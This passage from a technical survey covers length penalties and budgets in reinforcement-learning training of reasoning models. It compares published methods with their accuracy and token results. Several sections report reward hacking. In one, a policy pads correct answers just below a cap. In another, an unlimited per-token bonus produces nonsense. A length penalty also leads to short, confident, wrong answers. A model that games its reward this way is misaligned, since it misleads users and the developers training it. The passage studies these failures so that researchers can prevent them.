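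A size term without a gate isn't always harmful. The best single reward function, with an F1 of 0.787, gave 1, 2 or 3 points for one, two, or at least three lines of reasoning, whether or not the answer was right. The trained model wrote about six lines on average, with more in its correct answers (6.5) than in its wrong ones (5.5), a difference that empty padding would not produce. The bonus stopped growing at three lines, so it didn't reward padding beyond that, and the fixed rewards still favored correct answers. The F1 score is probably slightly too high, because the search ranked its functions on the same test questions.

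### Collapse without a length penalty

Outputs can also shrink when the reward contains no length term. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained models to make yes-or-no judgments for Netflix, such as whether a user's query touches on something sensitive. The reward was 1 if the verdict matched a human label and 0 otherwise. With GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's outputs began to shrink sharply after about 70 steps. On the query task, they fell from about 300 tokens to 170, and the F1 score, averaged over the two verdicts, dropped from 0.805 to 0.749.

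Dong and colleagues suggest that the policy improved faster by guessing than by reasoning, since guesses are often right on yes-or-no questions but almost never on competition problems. The standard GRPO loss may also have contributed, because it divides each rollout's update by its length, which favors short correct answers. But a variant that drops both this division and the division by the standard deviation still fell to 0.758. Mistral-7B improved from 0.724 to 0.765 under the same GRPO training, so the task alone doesn't cause the collapse either.

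A developer who sees outputs shrink under a length penalty therefore needs a run without the penalty before blaming it.

To stop the shrinking, Dong and colleagues tried three ways of rewarding length:

| Training on the query task | F1 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.805 | about 300 |
| Verdict only | 0.749 | about 170 |
| Plus a bonus for every token | 0.210 | 8,192 |
| Plus a charge for falling short of a target | 0.760 | about 990 |
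| Plus a bonus per token for correct answers below the target | 0.851 | about 980 |

With the unlimited bonus, the policy wrote nonsense until it hit the generation limit. With the penalty for falling short, it wrote coherent filler and then guessed. The last version, called length-penalized although it rewards length, gives a reward only when the verdict is right.

Outputs of almost the same length scored 0.760 and 0.851, so length by itself didn't help. In the printed formula, an answer loses the entire bonus once it reaches the target length, so a correct answer just short of the target earns the highest reward. The outputs settled just below 1,000 tokens, which is consistent with the policy padding answers up to a cap. Some of the 680 tokens it added to the original length may be reasoning, but the reward doesn't distinguish reasoning from filler in a correct answer.

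### Over-compression

A penalty can also do gradual damage without causing a collapse. In *Implicit Compression Regularization*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tracked this process through the correlation between length and correctness, which they computed within each group of eight rollouts and averaged over the batch. (They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who protected confident steps under a hard cap.) A negative correlation means that shorter answers to a problem are more often correct.

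Wang and colleagues trained with two penalties, DAPO's ramp and Kimi k1.5's comparison within the group, at coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 2. With both, the correlation between length and correctness started out negative and moved towards zero as outputs shrank. Larger coefficients shortened outputs faster but reduced accuracy more for the same reduction in length. The researchers explain that rewarding brevity is fairly safe at first, because the shorter answers in a group tend to be right. As training goes on, the penalty still favours short answers, even though they are no longer more likely to be right than long ones.

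They propose the sign of the correlation as a test: negative means the policy reasons too much, and positive means it reasons too little. The test would detect the problem too late, because accuracy was already falling while the correlation was still approaching zero. The length limit also distorts the correlation. Training cut off every output at 8,192 tokens, and an output without a final answer normally counts as wrong, so the longest outputs in a group are often wrong only because they were cut off. Once outputs fit within the limit, this no longer happens and the correlation rises, even if the policy has lost no useful reasoning.

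The test results don't depend on this interpretation. They are averages over seven math benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek distilled, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9%, 9,250 tokens | 68.4%, 8,809 tokens | 55.6%, 7,624 tokens |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.6%, 5,998 tokens | 69.5%, 5,689 tokens | 60.6%, 7,384 tokens |
| Kimi k1.5's penalty | 64.4%, 3,967 tokens | 60.3%, 2,993 tokens | 60.6%, 5,792 tokens |
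| DAPO's ramp | 67.6%, 4,311 tokens | 66.3%, 4,712 tokens | 61.6%, 5,585 tokens |
| ICR | 71.7%, 5,133 tokens | 71.3%, 4,716 tokens | 61.7%, 6,448 tokens |
| ICR with DAPO's ramp | 68.4%, 3,838 tokens | 67.5%, 4,101 tokens | 62.6%, 5,058 tokens |

The penalties lowered scores on the two Qwen3 models by between 3 and 9 points compared with GRPO alone, but did not lower them on the distilled model. Under ThinkPrune's caps, a distilled model likewise kept its accuracy while stronger reasoning models lost some.

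Wang and colleagues propose ICR as a remedy. It leaves the reward unchanged and reinforces the shortest correct answer in each group more strongly, as if that answer's advantage were higher by a fixed amount. Longer correct answers receive no penalty. On Qwen3-4B, ICR produced outputs of the same length as DAPO's ramp, and its accuracy was five points higher.

ICR's extra reinforcement isn't divided by the group's standard deviation as GRPO's rewards are, so it can't grow when all the answers are right. It also doesn't fade, because every group with a correct answer has a shortest correct one, whatever the correlation, and ICR keeps reinforcing it. Nor can the designer choose a target length. To get shorter outputs, Wang and colleagues had to add DAPO's ramp, and accuracy on both Qwen3 models dropped below that of GRPO without a penalty.

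### Outputs that run to the limit

Training for shorter outputs can even push them toward the maximum length. The failed truncation runs on MiMo-7B-RL moved in this direction, producing longer, repetitive outputs. A negative advantage makes the tokens in a long output less likely, but it doesn't determine which tokens become more likely instead. If the updates are large enough, repetitive text can become more likely, and a policy stuck in a loop rarely produces an end marker.

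GRPO does little to correct a model that has started repeating itself up to the generation limit. When every rollout for a prompt does this, all of them are equally long and wrong, so they get the same reward and the group provides no learning signal, however large the length penalty is. Recovery depends on some rollouts still stopping early.

Average length can hide the first signs that a length penalty is failing. If a tenth of the outputs run to the limit of 8,192 tokens and the rest stop at 1,000, the average is about 1,700, which might look like a healthy policy that writes 1,700 tokens every time. The share of outputs that reach the limit would reveal the problem immediately.

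Designers can try to penalize particular tokens instead of whole outputs. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) selects these tokens using the policy's own confidence. It standardizes each token's log-probability within its output, so a positive score means the policy was more confident in that token than usual. In one solution, the word "Wait" scored +0.47 near the start, where the model caught a misreading of the problem, and −4.13 much later, where it reopened a step it had already confirmed and generated 700 more tokens. The method treats high-scoring stretches as core text and the rest as redundant.

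One version of their method changes the advantages within correct answers only. Core tokens gain in proportion to their confidence score. If the answer's length L exceeds a budget B, each redundant token loses an amount proportional to

$$1-\frac{B}{L}$$

This penalty also levels off, reaching half its maximum at twice the budget and three quarters at four times the budget. Zeng and colleagues add it after GRPO normalizes the rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation can't magnify it. They reduce the budget as training proceeds.

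A second version lowers the log-probability of redundant tokens once a correct answer exceeds the budget, and removes the KL penalty from those tokens. It worked in the main tests, though it looks riskier because a log-probability has no lower limit and the KL penalty normally keeps the policy near fluent text. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 61.9% accuracy with 6,252 tokens to 62.7% with 1,476, while the version that changes advantages reached 68.3% with 2,313. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gained 1.6 points with the second version but lost 4.4 with the other. These tests cut off outputs at 8,192 tokens, which put the original models at a disadvantage because their AIME answers averaged more than 7,000 tokens.

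Confidence is a poor guard against repetition, though, because a language model can usually predict text it has just written. A repeated passage inside a correct answer may well count as core.

### A new bias in place of length

A length penalty can shorten outputs as intended and still make them worse in another way. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from UltraFeedback. They subtracted λ from the score for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran four random seeds at each setting.

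The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence in them and got fewer questions right on TriviaQA, where it has to write the answer itself. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so training on the reward model alone didn't cause the changes. The experiment used four seeds per setting, so the result is better replicated than the collapses described above. However, the penalty was large. At λ = 4, each token reduced the reward by 0.04, four times the rate that Fu and colleagues used, and theirs applied only after the first 300 tokens. The two experiments used different reward models, whose scores may not be on the same scale.

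A reward model favors several surface traits that tend to occur together, such as length and a confident tone. When a penalty removes the advantage of length, the policy raises its score through the other traits, which Lamparth and colleagues call *reward bias substitution*. A length penalty may also make answers sound more confident for a simpler reason. Hedges and caveats take up tokens, so the policy may drop them first to be brief, even if the reward model doesn't favor confidence. Training with the same penalty and a reward that doesn't depend on tone would help to separate the two explanations.

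Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, and such a check can miss this failure entirely. Suppose a designer finds that scores in the collection rise by 0.01 per token, after allowing for other traits, and subtracts exactly that. On the same collection, the corrected score no longer has any linear dependence on length, and its dependence on confidence is the same as before. The correction passes by construction. Training then changes which answers the policy writes. With reward $R$ and a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy is

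$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $x$ the prompt and $y$ the answer. The policy therefore moves towards whatever the corrected score rates highly, including answers that are rare or missing in the collection.

Lamparth and colleagues sort the possible outcomes by what happens to true quality and to the other biases:

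| True quality | Other biases stay the same | Another bias shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No benefit | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

There is a proof that no score computed on a fixed collection of answers can distinguish successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in it. For example, two corrected reward models might agree on every answer in the collection but disagree about short, confident, wrong answers, which the collection doesn't contain. Any test on the collection would give both models the same result, yet a policy trained on one would improve while a policy trained on the other would learn to give short, confident, wrong answers.

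ODIN's quality head looks like a real example of this gap. Its scores had almost no correlation with length on the preference data, but in Fu and colleagues' comparison, the policy trained on it gave the longest answers of any method.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testing the trained policy's own answers can separate the outcomes, provided the tester measures true quality and tracks the other biases. Both conditions are hard to meet. Developers use reward models because judging true quality is expensive, and testers can track only the traits they have thought of. Few people would have thought to count the word "galactic" before it came to dominate the stories in Baldo and colleagues' experiment.

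Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on at least two starting policies, either by training them or by picking the highest-scoring of several outputs, and reporting changes in length, confidence, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and correctness. They surveyed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than merely moved it.

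## Choosing the strength, target and timing

Some of the failed runs above used a penalty that was too strong, or applied it before the policy could solve the task. After choosing a shape, a designer has to decide how much the penalty can subtract, what length to aim for, and when in training to apply it.

### Keeping the penalty below the gaps in quality

If an answer that scores higher by at least Δ before the penalty should always get a higher total reward, the penalties on any two answers must differ by less than Δ. With a verifier that gives a score of 0 or 1, capping the penalty anywhere below 1 keeps every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. The cap has to be below 0.1 for a judge that grades in steps of 0.1.

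This protects individual answers but not success rates. In the earlier example of two answering styles, a penalty difference of 0.18 outweighed a ten-point accuracy advantage. A developer who wouldn't give up one percentage point of accuracy for any saving in tokens needs a penalty ceiling below 0.01.

The penalty must also be large enough to affect what the policy does, as *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* points out. Suppose padding can add 0.5 to a reward model's score, and quality differences of 0.2 matter. A penalty capped below 0.2 would still let padding raise the total reward, but one large enough to cancel the padding could make a short answer outscore a better, longer one. No cap avoids both problems, so the designer has to improve the reward model.

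GR3 calibrates its strength by checking that average-length top answers keep a positive advantage. Yang, Lin and Yu (2025), in *Think When You Need*, instead derive the limit from the scores in each group. For a policy trained on a reward model, they propose

$$r_i=s_i-\frac{c_i}{N}\,d_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the response's score, $N$ is the number of responses in the group, $d_i$ is the gap to the next lower score, and $c_i$ is the number of shorter responses that score at least as high. The lowest-scoring response has no lower neighbor, so its $d_i$ is the average of the other gaps.

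In this example, the last two columns give GRPO's advantages without and with the penalty:

| Response | Tokens | Score | $d$ | $c$ | Reward | Advantage without | Advantage with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.0 | +1.19 | +1.32 |
| B | 900 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 2.3 | +0.07 | −0.22 |
| C | 200 | 1.9 | 0.55 | 0 | 1.9 | −1.26 | −1.10 |

Only B loses reward, because A is shorter and better. C is also shorter than B but scores lower, so it doesn't count against B.

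Since $c_i$ is at most $N-1$, the penalty on a response is always smaller than the gap between its score and the next lower one. So the penalty never changes the order of two responses with different scores, however long they are. GRPO's normalization also keeps this order, but the penalty can still change the sign and scale of a response's advantage. B scored above the group's average before the penalty, but training with the penalty makes it less likely.

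The rule also does little to counter a reward model's bias toward length, because it penalizes the top-scoring response only if a shorter one ties with it. If padding A to 2,000 tokens raised its score to 3.1, A would keep the whole gain.

Yang and colleagues tested a related method that compares the answers in a group in pairs. When one answer is correct and the other is wrong, the correct one gains α and the wrong one loses α. When both are correct, the shorter gains β and the longer loses β. With β = 1, the lowest possible reward for a correct answer exceeds the highest for a wrong one if α > (N − 2)/2, which is 3 for a group of eight. They used α = 5. On five math tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 49.8% with 2,879 tokens, compared with 49.4% and 4,137 tokens without the length comparison. Each setting had one training run.

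In chat training, a language model compared the answers in groups of four, and any β below 5 would have preserved the ranking by quality. At β = 3, the reasoning before the answers nearly disappeared, while at β = 1 it shrank more gradually and the answers improved more. Preserving the ranking therefore doesn't determine how far outputs shrink.

*Learning When to Stop* (2025) tried a different safeguard, applying Kimi k1.5's penalty only to correct answers and shifting it so that it averaged zero. Only better accuracy could then raise a group's total reward. The model still lost accuracy as its reasoning got shorter, as expected from the earlier analysis of competition within groups.

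*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) corrects the advantages directly. It raises every correct answer's advantage to at least the smallest positive one in the group, and lowers any positive advantage for a wrong answer to zero. (Wrong answers can get positive advantages because outputs that exceed the limit score even lower.) For the four correct answers of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, this changes +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 to +1.34, +0.45, +0.45 and +0.45. Training no longer discourages the long correct answers, but it also gives the same advantage to correct answers of 2,000 to 4,000 tokens.

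Together with two other changes, this gave a 7-billion-parameter model 71.1% on four math tests with 4,656 tokens. Plain GRPO reached 71.3% with 7,263.

### Letting the strength follow the length

A designer who knows the acceptable average length can fix that number and let training find the strength. The goal becomes the highest reward possible with an average length of at most B tokens. A multiplier λ sets the strength of the penalty, and after each batch the trainer updates it:

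$$\lambda\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\lambda+\eta\left(\frac{\bar L}{B}-1\right),\,0,\,\Lambda\right)$$

Here $\bar L$ is the batch's average length, η is the step size and Λ is a ceiling. The multiplier rises when outputs exceed the budget on average and falls when they are within it.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, apply this to language models. (They are a different team from those behind LASER and DLER.) Each answer earns

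$$r-\lambda\max\!\left(0,\frac{L-B}{B}\right)$$

A ceiling of $B/(L_{\max}-B)$ ensures that a correct answer earns at least 0, even at the maximum length. With a budget $B$ of 1,500 tokens and a maximum length $L_{\max}$ of 4,000, the ceiling is 0.6.

The standard version of this method would use (L − B)/B without the zero floor, which also rewards every token saved below the budget. When Liu and colleagues tried this on a small math model with a budget of 550 tokens, outputs fell below 10 tokens and accuracy dropped from 40% to 8%. The model later recovered to a final accuracy almost matching LACONIC's.

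They trained DeepScaleR-1.5B with several budgets, and also with fixed multipliers at a budget of 1,000. The table gives averages over four math tests:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| GRPO, no length term | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| LACONIC, budget of 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| LACONIC, budget of 1,500 | 48.3% | 2,119 |
| LACONIC, budget of 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |
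| Fixed λ = 0.001 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
| Fixed λ = 0.01 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| Fixed λ = 0.05 | 41.5% | 1,528 |

At about 1,600 tokens, the adaptive multiplier scored more than five points higher than the fixed one. A likely reason is that λ falls once the average is within the budget, so long answers to hard problems lose less reward than they would under a fixed multiplier.

All of these runs had a generation limit of 4,000 tokens, and GRPO with no length term already shortened outputs by a third. Answers on the tests were longer than the budgets, because a budget constrains only the average over the training prompts. On AIME 2024, the model with a budget of 2,000 averaged 3,976 tokens. LACONIC uses the same budget for easy and hard problems, unlike LASER-D and the difficulty-aware version of DLER.

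Liu and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, the zero floor lowers accuracy by at most $B/L_{\max}$ compared with the best policy that meets the budget. For a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of 4,000, the bound allows a loss of 50 percentage points, so the experiments are more informative than the guarantee.

### Why the multiplier can oscillate

The multiplier λ adds up past violations, while the policy takes many steps to respond. Suppose the budget is 2,000 tokens, η is 0.005, and outputs average 3,000 tokens for the first 100 steps. Each step adds 0.0025 to λ, for a total of 0.25. λ is therefore at its highest when the average falls to 2,000 and meets the budget. If outputs then settle at 1,600 tokens, λ takes 250 steps to fall by the 0.25 it gained.

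During those steps the penalty can shorten outputs further. Once λ is near zero, outputs may grow again if longer answers are more accurate, and the cycle restarts. A smaller step size gives the policy more time to respond, and a lower ceiling limits how much λ can accumulate. A designer could also add a term proportional to the current excess, which disappears as soon as outputs meet the budget. In LACONIC's tests, step sizes from 0.001 to 0.01 all ended with 47.6% to 48.3% accuracy and about 2,100 tokens, so step size had little effect on the final result.

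Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) use the same update in *LEASH* and report how the multiplier λ moved. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distilled model with a target of 4,000 tokens, starting from outputs of about 9,000. λ overshot but did not oscillate. It peaked around step 150 and was close to zero by step 450. By then outputs had settled near 2,000 tokens, half the target. The target is only a maximum, so once λ reaches zero, the reward favors longer outputs only if they are more often correct.

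LEASH's rewards can't fall below −1, which is what a wrong answer already earns. The penalty therefore affects only correct answers. On four sets of competition problems, the results were:

| Model and target | Original | Fixed λ | Adaptive λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B, 4,000 | 33.1%, 15,727 tokens | 31.5%, 6,635 tokens | 33.9%, 5,873 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 12,000 | 75.5%, 19,553 tokens | 73.5%, 15,953 tokens | 74.6%, 14,428 tokens |
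| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 8,000 | 75.5%, 19,553 tokens | 69.9%, 12,072 tokens | 70.1%, 12,042 tokens |

The adaptive multiplier did better in the first two comparisons and made almost no difference in the third. Li and colleagues tried only one fixed value for each target, so a better fixed value might have done as well. In their abstract, they report 60% shorter outputs on both models, but the larger model's math outputs shrank by at most 38%.

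Both LACONIC and LEASH divide by the group's standard deviation, so λ largely cancels when every response in a group is correct. Adjusting λ therefore controls length less gradually than the update rule suggests.

A trainer can also base the coefficient on accuracy instead of length. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) strengthens the penalty while the model performs well and weakens it when shortening becomes excessive. It reports over 50% fewer tokens at comparable accuracy, while training with a fixed penalty collapsed. *APR* (2026) sets the coefficient by comparing the model's accuracy with a reference model's. ACOER, described earlier, is similar. With these methods, the designer chooses how much accuracy to protect, and the final length depends on the model.

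### Alternating tight and loose caps

In *SIRI*, Wen, Bai and colleagues (2025) change the length limit on a schedule, not in response to the policy. They noticed that DeepScaleR became more accurate during an early training stage with an 8,000-token cap, even as its outputs got shorter. They suspected that this left room for more exploration under a looser cap, and that alternating between the tighter and looser caps would help further.

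SIRI uses an ordinary hard cap, which at step t is

$$L=\frac{L_{\max}+L_{\min}}{2}+\frac{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}{2}\cos\frac{2\pi t}{T}$$

The main runs used $L_{\max}$ = 16,384 and $L_{\min}$ = 8,192, with three cycles of T = 640 steps. The cap is therefore tightest at step 320 and fully loose again at step 640. For the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distilled model, AIME 2024 scores developed as follows:

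| Stage | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.2% | 12,333 |
| First compressed model | 33.3% | 8,065 |
| Second compressed model | 38.1% | 7,266 |
| Third compressed model | 40.4% | 7,093 |
| Third expanded model | 43.6% | 10,049 |
| Comparison: one tight stage, then one loose stage | 42.8% | 10,453 |

The last row suggests how much the alternation itself contributed. With similar training time, a single switch from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens came within a point of the final SIRI model. On AIME 2025, the gap was 1.3 points for the smaller model and 4.6 for the 7-billion-parameter one. The benefit is clearer in the compressed models. The larger one scored 56.1% on AIME 2024 using 6,122 tokens, while the model trained with a single switch scored 57.6% using 9,983.

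Output length reached its highs and lows 100 to 200 steps after the cap did. In a 320-step cycle, the cap would be fully loose 160 steps after its tightest point, while outputs might still be shrinking. This delay may explain why accuracy fell sharply during the tight phases of 320- and 480-step cycles, but only mildly during those of 640-step cycles. The same kind of delay makes a multiplier overshoot.

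Wen and colleagues also compared gradual and sudden changes to the cap. Accuracy fell less when the cap tightened gradually and rose more when it loosened suddenly. They conclude that a designer should tighten the cap smoothly and allow a long period at the loose setting. However, each of their schedules tightened and loosened the cap in the same way, so they didn't test the combination this advice implies.

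### Waiting until the policy is right

Penalizing length early in training is risky when the policy still fails most problems, as the collapses on GSM8K showed. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes two methods that make the penalty depend on accuracy. Short-RL turns it off when accuracy in the batch drops, and ASRR applies it only after the policy reaches a target accuracy. Lee and colleagues note that Short-RL, which penalizes only correct answers, made training more stable, but they consider the reasons an open question.

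*Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) limits the penalty to a share of the groups in each batch. It reports 47.3% shorter reasoning and a 1.48% gain in accuracy. When the share was too large, the model struggled to maintain its accuracy, and training problems that were too easy made its reasoning collapse quickly. Shortening the reasoning too fast also removed lines of reasoning before the model had adjusted to working without them. The paper suggests returning to plain GRPO for a while if outputs approach the length at which accuracy collapses.

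A simple accuracy threshold can turn the penalty on and off by chance. If a policy solves 60% of problems on average, its accuracy on a batch of 128 problems has a standard error of up to about four percentage points. With a threshold of 60%, the penalty would switch on and off repeatedly even if the policy stayed the same. A running average over several batches would reduce this switching, as would separate thresholds for turning the penalty on and off.

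Wang and colleagues report that output length often rises early in reinforcement learning and then falls. Without a comparison run, a penalty introduced near the peak could appear to cause a decline that would have happened anyway.

### How short is too short

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* examines what response length a designer should aim for. The study trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on math with several length-control methods, including Arora and Zanette's sigmoid, each at several strengths. It also trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base on math, and the DeepSeek model on code, using a per-token penalty that is stronger on problems the policy often solves. The resulting models differ in average response length but were otherwise trained similarly.

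In many cases, accuracy rose with length, peaked, and then leveled off or fell. The DeepSeek model did best at an intermediate length on all four math tests, and the same was true on the code tests. The largest difference was on AIME 2024, where the best penalized version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the unpenalized version scored 19.5% with over 12,000.

The best length varied with the model and the test. For Qwen3-1.7B, training without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalized run. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the math tests, Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 27.4% to 35.6% as its outputs grew. Both Qwen models kept improving with length on that test, so even their longest outputs may have been too short for it.

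The pattern for the DeepSeek model persisted when the researchers compared runs with equal computing time, so training on fewer tokens doesn't fully explain the strongly penalized models' lower scores. It also persisted when they doubled the test limit to 64,000 tokens, so truncation probably didn't cause the decline at long lengths.

In preliminary runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the batch settings also affected output length. When the trainer generated answers to 512 prompts and then updated the policy on 32 prompts at a time, outputs shrank and test scores fell. When it used 64 prompts for both steps, outputs grew and scores stayed stable.

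To find out why longer outputs could lower accuracy, the researchers sampled many answers to each problem. They measured *mode accuracy*, the share of problems whose most frequent answer is correct, and *mode leakage*, the average share of samples that give any answer other than the most frequent one. As outputs grew longer, mode accuracy kept rising even where ordinary accuracy leveled off or fell, but at long lengths mode leakage rose too.

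Suppose a medium-length policy's most frequent answer is right on 85% of problems, and 90% of its samples give that answer. Ignoring correct answers outside the most frequent group, a single sample is right about 77% of the time. If a longer policy's most frequent answer is right on 90% of problems but only 80% of its samples give it, a single sample is right 72% of the time. The medium-length policy is better for a developer who will use a single answer, while the longer one is better for a developer who can sample many answers and take the most common.
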